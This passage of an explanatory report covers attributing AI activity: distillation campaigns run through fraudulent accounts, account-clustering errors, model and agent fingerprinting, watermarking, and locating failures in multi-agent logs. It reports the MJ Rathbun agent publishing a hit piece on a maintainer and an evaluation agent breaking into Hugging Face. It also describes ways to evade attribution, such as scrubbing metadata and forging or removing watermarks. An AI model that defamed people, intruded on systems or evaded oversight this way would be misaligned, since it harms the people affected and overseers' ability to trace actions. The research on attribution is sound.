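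The metadata seems to be the strongest evidence, because a shared reseller wouldn't by itself explain why requests could be traced to a laboratory's staff. The payment and timing evidence is more ambiguous. Anthropic thought DeepSeek's synchronised traffic suggested "load balancing", or spreading requests across accounts, but a reseller would also have reason to do that. Many customers also switch to a new model as soon as it comes out, though such a large and sudden shift fits a single operator better than hundreds of independent ones.

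The laboratories got access through commercial proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic separated the two, or how many of the network's accounts the 24,000 includes. If it includes most of them, it is largely a count of one reseller's accounts.

Anthropic also didn't publish the metadata, a list of the accounts or an error rate. It would be most useful to know how many accounts had identifying metadata of their own, and how many Anthropic attributed because they were linked to accounts that did. Publishing some of this could expose detection methods and personal data, which is a decent reason to withhold it. But outsiders can't check the grouping the way anyone can check a Bitcoin cluster.

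### Replies and later accusations

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusation. Much of the outside debate was about whether the laboratories had done anything wrong, and Fortune (2026) covered where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Whether Anthropic had grouped the accounts correctly is a separate issue.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba hadn't responded to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress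 (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

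Three US agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. The advisory gives Anthropic's account some support but may not be independent of it, because Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists automated cleaning of request metadata among the tactics in the advisory. If this tactic becomes common, investigators will lose the kind of evidence that was most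 useful in February.

Anthropic's September report names seven laboratories and gives much more detail. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, at least 122 million more than the June letter could have included for those months. Even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, those additional exchanges would take more than 40 days. The campaign may have run close to its peak for much of June and July, or Anthropic may have later attributed exchanges it had at first missed.

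According to the report, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had set up its own proxy service through a shell company, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. That selection is suggestive, but a reseller with no link to MiniMax might also sell only the most popular American models.

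Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the replies as if they came from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. One customer was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who had no way of knowing that Claude was involved. Grouping the accounts would lead an investigator to the proxy service or to Moonshot, not to the engineer who wrote the request.

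### How one reseller merges 75 accounts

Suppose three unrelated operators have 40, 25 and 10 accounts, and the linking rule correctly connects each operator's accounts. Each operator also sends one account's traffic through the same reseller. Those three accounts now share a network address, so the rule links them to each other and merges all 75 accounts into one group. Pairwise precision, the share of grouped pairs that truly belong together, is then

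$$\frac{\binom{40}{2} + \binom{25}{2} + \binom{10}{2}}{\binom{75}{2}} = \frac{780 + 300 + 45}{2{,}775} \approx 41\%$$

Recall is still 100%, because the rule didn't separate any accounts that belong together. The smallest operator fares worst, because each of its ten accounts is now grouped with 74 others, of which only nine (12%) are its own. If one of the 40 accounts did something harmful, the small operator might lose all ten.

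One remedy is to discount common traits, much as match weights do for two records. This works if the data include thousands of accounts that use the reseller's address. But if only these three do, the address looks rare, and the rule will treat it as strong evidence of a shared operator. Conversely, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, so a trait they all shared might be discounted as too common. Frequency alone can't distinguish a popular reseller from a large operator, so the investigator needs to find out whose address it is.

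Another remedy is to require two independent links. The three accounts share only an address, so they would no longer be grouped. However, some of an operator's real accounts may also be connected by only one trait. If that is true of ten of the 40 accounts, those ten drop out of the group, and recall falls to 69%. Traits with the same cause should also count as one link. For example, accounts may share an address, a card and a type of email address because the same reseller opened them.

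The investigator can also review "bridging" accounts, whose removal would split a group. This example has three, and a reviewer who saw that they shared only the reseller's address could cut the links between them. This would restore the correct groups, whereas removing the accounts would lose some true pairs.

| Method | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 75 | 41% | 100% |
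| Two independent links | 30, 25, 10 and ten single accounts | 100% | 69% |
| Review, then remove the bridging accounts | 39, 24, 9 and three single accounts | 100% | 94% |
| Review, then cut the false links | 40, 25, 10 | 100% | 100% |

Review takes time, and it works only if removing a single account would split the group. If each operator sent ten accounts through the reseller, no single account would have that effect, so none would stand out. It would then be better to remove all the links that depend on the same address and see whether the group splits.

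### Different operators, same behaviour

Similar behaviour can also link accounts that have different operators. Two people who install the same agent framework and choose the same model may send nearly identical system prompts, call the same tools in the same order and retry after the same delay. These similarities identify the software rather than the operator. Model fingerprints, which try to recognise a model from its output, have the same limitation.

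In an example from Anthropic, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless by itself, but the company became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The coordination matters because a template from a popular tutorial could also turn up on hundreds of accounts. Different operators can share unusual techniques too. In September, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used the same method to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Grouping accounts by that method alone would have merged two of the laboratories that Anthropic was trying to tell apart.

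A better comparison is with other users of the same software. If 90% of accounts on a framework send the same system prompt, sharing that prompt is almost no evidence that two accounts have the same operator. A private file path or an unusual spelling mistake that the operator added to the prompt would be much stronger evidence.

### The unknown operator of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent used the name "MJ Rathbun", and Willison noticed crustacean emoji on its profile. These pointed to OpenClaw, an agent framework whose users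 often choose such symbols. The agent did run on OpenClaw, but the emoji couldn't identify its operator because the framework has many users.

The AI Incident Database's entry *Scott Shambaugh* lists neither the operator nor the underlying model as identified. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and the operator rotated between several models.

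That setup left few of the shared traits used to group accounts. If the agent's accounts had nothing visible in common with the operator's personal ones, outsiders had nothing to link them by. Rotating models would also have split the requests between providers, so each provider may have seen only part of the run. GitHub or the model providers may still be able to identify the operator. GitHub probably has a record of the IP addresses the agent signed in from, and the model providers may know who paid, but Shambaugh had access to neither.

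The operator called the project a "social experiment" and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. An anonymous person can prove control of an agent by making its account publish a phrase someone else chose. That wouldn't show whether the claim about the post was true. To check the claim, an investigator would need the operator's instructions and the agent's transcript from before the post went up.

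## Recognising an agent by its text and behaviour

Outsiders trying to find out who ran MJ Rathbun had little evidence beyond what the agent had written and done in public. A fingerprint or watermark in such material can sometimes reveal which model or agent product was involved. A fingerprint is an unintended regularity, such as words a model uses unusually often or the order in which it uses its tools, and anyone with enough samples can look for one. A watermark is a signal that someone inserts with a secret key while the model generates its output, so it helps only if someone set it up beforehand.

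### Fingerprints in text

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers from eight models, each from a different family, to 799 prompts. A simple classifier identified the right model for 81% of the answers. A version that used only words and short character sequences reached 80%, so most of the signal was in the wording. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an earlier test on five chat systems in which accuracy was 97.1% on the original text and 88.9% with word order removed.

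Accuracy depends heavily on the conditions:

| Test by Modarres and colleagues | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight families, original answers | 81% | 12.5% |
| The same answers, paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation | 56% | 12.5% |
| Only 50 words of the altered answers | 22–27% | 12.5% |
| Tasks that rewrite or combine supplied texts | 36–39% | 12.5% |
| Two models from the Llama family | 61–72% | 50% |

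The fourth row matters most for multi-agent systems, because subagents often summarise or rework text that others wrote. The classifier also assigns every text to one of its eight models, even if a ninth model or a person wrote it.

Instructions can change an agent's style too. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told five older models to pose as GPT-4o, and a style classifier then identified only 29.6% of the cases correctly. Their own method reached 96%. The investigator asks the agent to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool call, then records which errors occur and how the agent repairs them. This requires access to a working agent, so the method can't be used when only a text is available.

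### Coding agents on GitHub

Developers often run a coding agent on their own computer and submit its work under their own name as a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, tried to recognise which of five agents was behind each of 33,580 pull requests. The F1 score was 0.96 when each agent counted in proportion to its share of the data (weighted F1) and 0.84 when all five counted equally (macro F1). The scores differ because OpenAI Codex, which produced 65% of the requests, was easy to recognise (F1 of 0.98), while Claude Code, which produced 1.4%, was much harder (0.56).

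The agents differed mainly in how they described their changes. On a balanced sample, recognising the agent from descriptions and commit messages (the notes saved with each change) gave an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.59 from the code. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex was notably brief.

These results exclude text in which an agent names itself, such as the "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line that Claude Code adds. Ghaleb's earlier study of the same agents, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), reported an F1 of 97.2% and listed multi-line commits as a mark of Codex. The later study found that Codex's commits were unusually short, and that these added lines had made other agents' one-line messages look longer. Restoring the lines raised the F1 for Claude Code in a text-only test from 0.45 to 0.72, so an accuracy figure may partly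 measure how often agents name themselves.

A signature is good evidence of which agent wrote a text, but one agent can quote another's signature. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 98 entries among 4.1 million reviews matched more than one agent, usually for this reason. A missing signature is weaker evidence. At least 5% of the pull requests that Ghaleb's dataset labelled as human contained explicit signs of an AI agent.

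Fingerprints also become less reliable over time. When Ghaleb trained the text-only classifier on the earliest 70% of the requests and tested it on the rest, macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, although the whole dataset covered only about seven months.

### Habits in using tools and websites

Agents that write very little can still have recognisable habits. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents by the order of their actions and identified the right one 85.7% of the time. In Claude 4's runs, 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another. Some of this accuracy comes from the harness, the program around the model, since two rigid harnesses left patterns that were almost perfectly recognisable on their own. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were hard to tell apart, and a model trained on another model's runs picked up some of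 that model's habits.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's traits from the effects of its task and harness. They measured 318 features of language and behaviour in runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses. After they adjusted for the task and the harness, only 79 features were stable, consistent across tasks and different enough between models to be useful. A striking habit in one log may therefore come from the task or the harness rather than the model. Newer models also had different profiles from older ones, so a reference sample needs to come from the right version.

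A website can record clicks, scrolling and typing. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, used them to tell seven browsing agents from people and from each other. Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one of the seven. Each agent has its own harness, so the result doesn't show that a website can identify the model behind an agent.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can be identified from their behaviour by running 14 of them in the same harness. With a complete session, the average F1 was about 0.75, and the best model reached 0.96 on one set of tasks. After only ten events, the average was 0.27. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another. Changing the instructions on a shopping task cut F1 from 0.917 to 0.443, but retraining on sessions with the new instructions raised it to 0.955. The models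 were still distinguishable, but by different patterns, so an investigator needs reference sessions with the same harness and similar instructions.

### Agents that the classifier has never seen

Real investigations will often involve an agent that isn't among the candidates. Ghaleb left each coding agent out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could tell that its pull requests were unfamiliar. Given one pull request from a known agent and one from the missing agent, the classifier ranked the missing agent's as less familiar 84% of the time on average. Ghaleb considers this good enough for "triage rather than adjudication", which seems right.

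For browsing agents, Lugoloobi and colleagues' equivalent figure ranged from 38% for Seed 2.0 Lite, which is worse than chance, to 84% for GPT-5.4. Yet Seed was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it. High accuracy on known agents therefore doesn't show that a method can detect a new one.

The best recent results come from an active test in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, three pairs of small coding tasks. In one, the first test run fails with a temporary error, which shows how the agent recovers. With separate references for each of three harnesses, the method identified 91–99% of runs when every model was registered. When unregistered models were included, it correctly accepted 71–76% of runs by registered models and wrongly accepted 12–15% of runs by unregistered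 ones. The test is useful for checking whether a service is running the model it advertises, but it can't be applied to a session that has already ended.

### A worked example with base rates

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 sessions, and 50 of them are agent B's. A fingerprint recognises 95% of B's sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The expected numbers are:

| | B's sessions | Other sessions | Total |
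|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| Not flagged | 2.5 | 9,751 | 9,753.5 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged sessions that are really B's is

$$\frac{47.5}{246.5} \approx 19\%$$

About four out of five matches are wrong, even though the test sounds accurate. A match still raises the probability that a session is the agent's from 0.5% to 19%, but nobody should block or accuse an agent on that basis.

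Other evidence can change this a great deal. A match multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.02 = 47.5$. Suppose gateway and network logs narrow the search to five equally likely sessions, exactly one of which is B's. The odds that any given session is B's then start at 1 to 4, and a match raises the probability to about 92%, before we consider the results for the other four. Where possible, the investigator should use the logs to narrow the field first.

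We can try the same calculation with Wang and colleagues' results. On one harness, their method correctly accepted 76% of runs by 16 registered models and wrongly accepted 15% of runs by unregistered ones. Suppose one registered model produced 50 sessions and unregistered models produced the other 9,950. The method would identify about 38 of the 50 and make about 1,490 false matches. If the false matches were spread evenly across the 16 registered models, 29% of the matches to that one model would be correct. If the method attributed them all to that model, only 2.5% would be. The true share is probably in between, since the method is likely to mistake an unregistered model for a closely related registered one.

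The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on the other sessions that could have taken the action. If those sessions ran the same model in the same harness with similar instructions, the fingerprint might flag nearly all of them, and a match would be almost no evidence of which session acted. This situation is common because an orchestrator and its subagents often run the same model.

### How Implicit Execution Tracing works

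Watermarks can separate agents that share a model, because each agent can have its own key. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose Implicit Execution Tracing (IET) for cases where several agents contributed to a text and the logs are gone. It works like this:

1. Each agent gets a key, and a trusted auditor keeps a registry of which key belongs to whom.
2. Before the agent chooses its next token (a word or part of one), software uses the key and the preceding text to shuffle the model's vocabulary. The key also determines a fixed pattern of high and low values across the shuffled list.
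3. The software slightly raises the probability of tokens at the high values and lowers it for tokens at the low ones. The agent then picks a token in the usual way.
4. Later, the auditor repeats the shuffle for every token in the final text with every key in the registry, and looks up the value where each token landed.
5. The auditor averages these values over a sliding window. The right key should give a positive average, and the others should give roughly zero.
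6. An algorithm looks for points where the lead of the top-scoring agent changes, divides the text there and assigns each piece to the agent with the highest score.

If $v_a(j)$ is the value at token $j$ under agent $a$'s key, the agent's score $S_a$ for a window of $w$ tokens starting at $t$ is

$$S_a(t) = \frac{v_a(t) + v_a(t+1) + \dots + v_a(t+w-1)}{w}$$

Here are some invented scores for a 256-token report:

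| Tokens | A's key | B's key | C's key | Likely writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.05 | A |
| 65–128 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.04 | A |
| 129–192 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.08 | B |
| 193–256 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.29 | C |

The auditor would conclude that A wrote the first half and that B and C followed, in that order.

A short window can match the wrong key by chance, while a long one may contain several agents' writing. If each value were either +1 or −1, the average under a wrong key would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{w}$ for a window of $w$ tokens, or 0.25 for 16 tokens and 0.125 for 64. In Nian and colleagues' tests, 64 tokens worked best.

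### What the IET tests found

The main tests used conversations among four to six agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B and arranged in a star, chain or tree. Each combination of arrangement and number of agents had 484 samples.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent | Similarity of hand-offs (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, from the text alone | 19–32% | Not measured |
| Statistical model of each agent's writing | 73–77% | 0.78–0.83 |
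| KGW, an earlier watermark | 79–83% | 0.40–0.62 |
| IET | 82–87% | 0.91–0.95 |

IET was only a few percentage points better than KGW at assigning tokens, but much better at recovering the hand-offs. The hand-off score compares which agent's passage directly follows which in the final text, not who sent messages to whom. If B and C worked in parallel and A pasted B's answer before C's, the text would suggest a hand-off from B to C that never happened.

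Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks. A language model then correctly identified the agent responsible at most 4% of the time, compared with 22–24% when IET restored the names.

Ordinary editing weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by about 5 points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. In these tests, the auditor already knew where each passage began and ended, so the loss could be larger in practice.

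IET also makes the strong assumptions that every agent cooperates and that the software can change token probabilities during generation. A company that uses a model through a vendor's ordinary interface usually can't change these probabilities, so the vendor would have to add the marks. The auditor has to keep the keys secret, because someone with an agent's key could produce text that appears to be that agent's. The experiments used consecutive ID numbers for the agents, which was enough to measure accuracy, but real keys would have to be hard to guess. Nian and colleagues don't test deliberate removal or forgery. Forgery is a realistic concern, since *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that attackers can forge text watermarks.

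### Marks in actions, and marks for accounts

A text watermark helps little when the agent's output is a tool call. *TRACE* (2026) explains that most of the marked tokens disappear when software turns the agent's decision into a structured command. *AgentMark* (2026) instead hides an identifier in the agent's planning choices, such as which tool to use next. But a task may involve few such choices. *TRACE* counted about 1.4 usable groups of decisions per task on one benchmark and 23 to 25 decision steps on another, far fewer than the tokens in a typical report. These marks can also be fragile. According to Ji and colleagues, rewording what the agent observed cut recovery of AgentMark's identifier to 16.8%, and renaming a tool can break the decoding in earlier schemes.

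A provider could also give each customer a different key, as *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) suggests. A mark might then lead to an account instead of just a model. But searching many keys creates another base-rate problem. If each wrong key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a text, searching a million customers' keys would produce about 100 false matches. The provider would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore a longer text.

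### How much weight to give a match

A model fingerprint can suggest which vendor to ask for logs that lead to an account, but it doesn't identify the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the right log entry while the agent is still active. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent will read. The vendor then searches its logs for that string within a narrow period. This would have helped in 2026, when an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from the traffic which vendor to contact.

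Even a correct match may identify who wrote the text rather than who sent it. If A writes a paragraph and B quotes it in an email, a watermark can show that the words are A's, although B decided to send them. If B rewrites the paragraph, A's watermark may be lost. The text can't show who gave the instruction or whose authority B used.

A reliable log entry that ties the action to an agent instance should therefore count for much more than a similarity in style. A watermark deserves more weight than a fingerprint if the keys were secure and the passage is long, but it is still only evidence about who generated the words. Both are most useful as a check on the logs. In Hou and colleagues' test, the agent's transcript named the wrong model. A fingerprint that didn't match that model would have given an investigator a reason to check the gateway's log.

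## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Even if the logs record every agent's identity correctly, an investigator may not know whose action caused a wrong payment, because several agents can contribute to it and the one that made it may only have followed the others' instructions. Developers face the same problem whenever a system of several agents fails at a task, and researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis. In most methods, a language model called the judge reads the log of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, the point after which nothing could have prevented the failure.

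### The agent that erred and the agent that should have noticed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest one from which every feasible continuation fails. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the run up to step $t$, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ the set of ways it could continue, and $\Omega$ the outcome, with 0 for failure. Then

$$t^* = \min\{t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \text{ for every } \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})\}$$

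and the responsible agent is the one that acted at step $t^*$.

In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through. Here is a version with invented details:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, the orchestrator | Asks B for the refund limit |
| 2 | B, a researcher | Answers "$500" without looking it up (the limit is $50) |
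| 3 | A | Drafts a refund of $400 |
| 4 | C, the verifier | Approves the draft without checking the limit |
| 5 | A | Pays the refund |

B made the mistake, but the run was recoverable until C approved the draft. The decisive step is therefore step 4, and C is responsible. If the system had no verifier, B would be responsible for the same behaviour.

The formula alone doesn't give this result, because A could still have looked up the limit before paying, so the failure became unavoidable only at step 5. Chen and colleagues count a chance of recovery only if some component has the explicit job of checking. To apply their rule, an investigator has to know each agent's role, which is usually recorded in the system's configuration and not in its list of calls.

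Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, uses a different test, which *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also adopts. The test replaces one action with a correct one, keeps everything before it, and reruns the rest. If the task now succeeds, that action was a decisive error, and the earliest decisive error is the root cause. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have prevented the wrong refund. Step 2 comes first, so under this test the failure is attributed to B.

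Both answers are reasonable. B is the right answer for someone who wants to know where the trouble began, and C for someone who wants to know which safeguard failed. Anyone reporting a finding should state which definition they used, since a reader who sees only "C was responsible" may assume that C got the limit wrong. A, the orchestrator, is not to blame under either definition, even though A made the payment and an ordinary log would show A's name next to it.

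### Five ways to search a log

Chen and colleagues compared five procedures on their benchmark, TraceElephant, with GPT-4o as the judge. The middle column below gives a simple count for a log of 32 steps, assuming that in binary search the judge sees only the part of the log still being searched.

| Procedure | Work for 32 steps | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 1 call, 32 steps to read | 62.2% | 28.1% |
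| Step by step | Up to 32 calls, 528 steps to read | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 5 calls, 62 steps to read | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that retrieves fields | Depends on what it opens | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Replay with one step changed | The same, plus up to 3 partial reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A judge that reads the whole text at once uses little compute, but it has to find one step in it, and the text may be too long for the judge to use well.

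The step-by-step procedure shows the judge the log one step at a time and stops when the judge picks a step. The judge rereads the earlier steps each time, which takes a lot of compute, and it never sees what happened after the step it is judging. Small errors also compound. If the judge wrongly stops at 5% of non-decisive steps and the decisive step is the twentieth, it reaches the decisive step only $0.95^{19} \approx 38\%$ of the time.

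In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the decisive step, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The search can't correct a wrong decision later. Even if each decision is right 90% of the time, five in a row will all be right only 59% of the time.

The retrieving agent can list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any step, and submit an answer. This approach suits long logs, though the agent may never open the field that matters.

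Replay starts with the retrieving agent, which proposes up to three candidate steps and predicts what would have happened without the mistake. The software reruns the task up to the candidate step, changes that step's input to try to prevent the mistake, and checks the next three steps. Chen and colleagues don't run the task to the end, because later steps vary too much between runs and many failures come from the system's design. Their replay can therefore show that a change improved the next few steps, but not that the task would have succeeded.

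Replay also needs a working copy of the system, with its websites and databases in roughly their original state. The copy should be isolated, since repeating the refund example on the live system could pay the customer twice. Because an agent may act differently on a second run even when nothing has changed, the investigator should also replay the step several times without the change. If the mistake disappears in half of those runs, its disappearance after the change is weak evidence.

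### What the judge gets to see

Who&When drew its failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, even a developer couldn't reliably attribute the failure from such a log.

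TraceElephant, released in April 2026, has 220 failures from three systems, with the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. It also has metadata, such as each system's design and its agents' prompts and tools. Removing some of this information shows how much each part helps the retrieving agent:

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
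| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In the refund example, a log of outputs would show C's approval, but not whether C had received the refund policy. If C hadn't, whoever assembled its input may be at fault.

Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points over outputs alone. Replay added only 3 more points, or about seven of the 220 failures. An investigator with limited time should try to get the missing inputs before building a replay environment.

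These figures apply only when the judge knows the correct answer to the task, or at least whether the software tests passed. Without that information, the retrieving agent's accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the responsible agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, most failures began early, but step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of the run, compared with 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may look harmless until another agent tries to carry it out, so these methods are likely to miss an orchestrator's early errors.

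Agent accuracy needs a baseline too. About half of the failures came from agents that browsed websites, edited code or otherwise acted on outside systems. A rule that always blamed such an agent might be fairly accurate without reading the log, but Chen and colleagues don't report that baseline.

### Newer models on injected and natural failures

*Who&When Pro* is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, so the step where the failure started is known without annotators. *AgenTracer* had already used fault injection and replay to label failures automatically, and trained a small model on the labeled failures.

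In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (October 2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues tested several newer models on 1,750 text runs from Who&When Pro and 219 from TraceElephant. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, together with the program around it, on failures from other datasets.

| Judge | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: step | TraceElephant: agent | TraceElephant: step |
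|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 70.4% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.0% | 72.4% | 47.0% | 32.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 51.3% | 59.8% | 52.1% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 57.2% | 49.7% | 25.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 69.4% | 57.4% | 70.8% | 28.9% |

The large models found the right step far more often on Who&When Pro than on TraceElephant, where they did about as well as GPT-4o had with full traces. With 219 runs, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about six points, so the scores in the table don't reliably rank the four large models at finding the step on TraceElephant. *CatchBench* (2026) also had too few runs, 126, to separate the scores of eight judges.

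On Who&When Pro, the large models named the right step more often than the right agent. This is odd, because anyone who knows the step should be able to look up who acted at it. *BLADE* (2026) reports that some labels give only an agent and a round of discussion, which may explain this. If several agents spoke in that round, a judge could choose the right round but the wrong speaker. Where each step has a single author, an investigator should take the agent's name from the log rather than from the judge.

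Jin and colleagues did even better on Who&When Pro, with 91.4% of steps right. Their method feeds the run to Qwen3.5-27B and uses a small trained network to rank the steps from the model's internal activations. For this test, they trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On TraceElephant, after training on different data, it found 35.7% of the steps in one system and 27.0% in another. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, reached 63.6% on Who&When Pro and 29.4% and 15.9% on the two TraceElephant systems. (Su and colleagues used different subsets, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.)

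Part of the gap between the benchmarks is due to the number of steps to choose from. Random guessing found the injected error 25.7% of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 12.5% and 5.9% on the TraceElephant systems. Injection can also leave clues. In one set of runs from a text game, no reasoning follows the faulty step, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Before testing its own method, *BLADE* removed metadata that revealed where errors had been injected. A high score on Who&When Pro may therefore partly measure how well a method recognises injection, which doesn't help it locate the cause of a natural failure.

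GPT-4o had done better on TraceElephant when it read the whole log at once, but Luna scored only 33.3% that way on Who&When Pro, about half its step-by-step score. It would be sensible to try both procedures on a few known failures from the system under investigation.

Finding the approximate location of a failure is much easier than naming the exact step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models on long runs. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps 48.7% of the time. For failures in one TraceElephant system, the first choice of Jin and colleagues' method was the labelled step 35.7% of the time, and its top five included that step 78.0% of the time. Five random guesses would also succeed fairly often in the shorter runs, but a shortlist of five steps is still useful to someone who will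 read all five.

### Disputes about the right answer

These scores depend on labels that experts disagree about. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 logs, a collection called MP-Bench. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. The experts had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code.

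The annotators of TraceElephant agreed more. Before discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Their task was easier because each annotator chose one step per run instead of marking every bad one. They later settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the published labels are unanimous and don't show which cases were in doubt.

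In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by marking reasonable answers as wrong. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their measure, nDCG, has a maximum of 1 and gives the most credit for placing the steps that the most experts marked near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer logs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, while random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. This is good evidence that models notice many of the problems that experts notice. It doesn't show that they can pick the decisive step, because the measure gives some credit for steps that only one expert marked. Combining models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82, which is a decent reason to use more than one.

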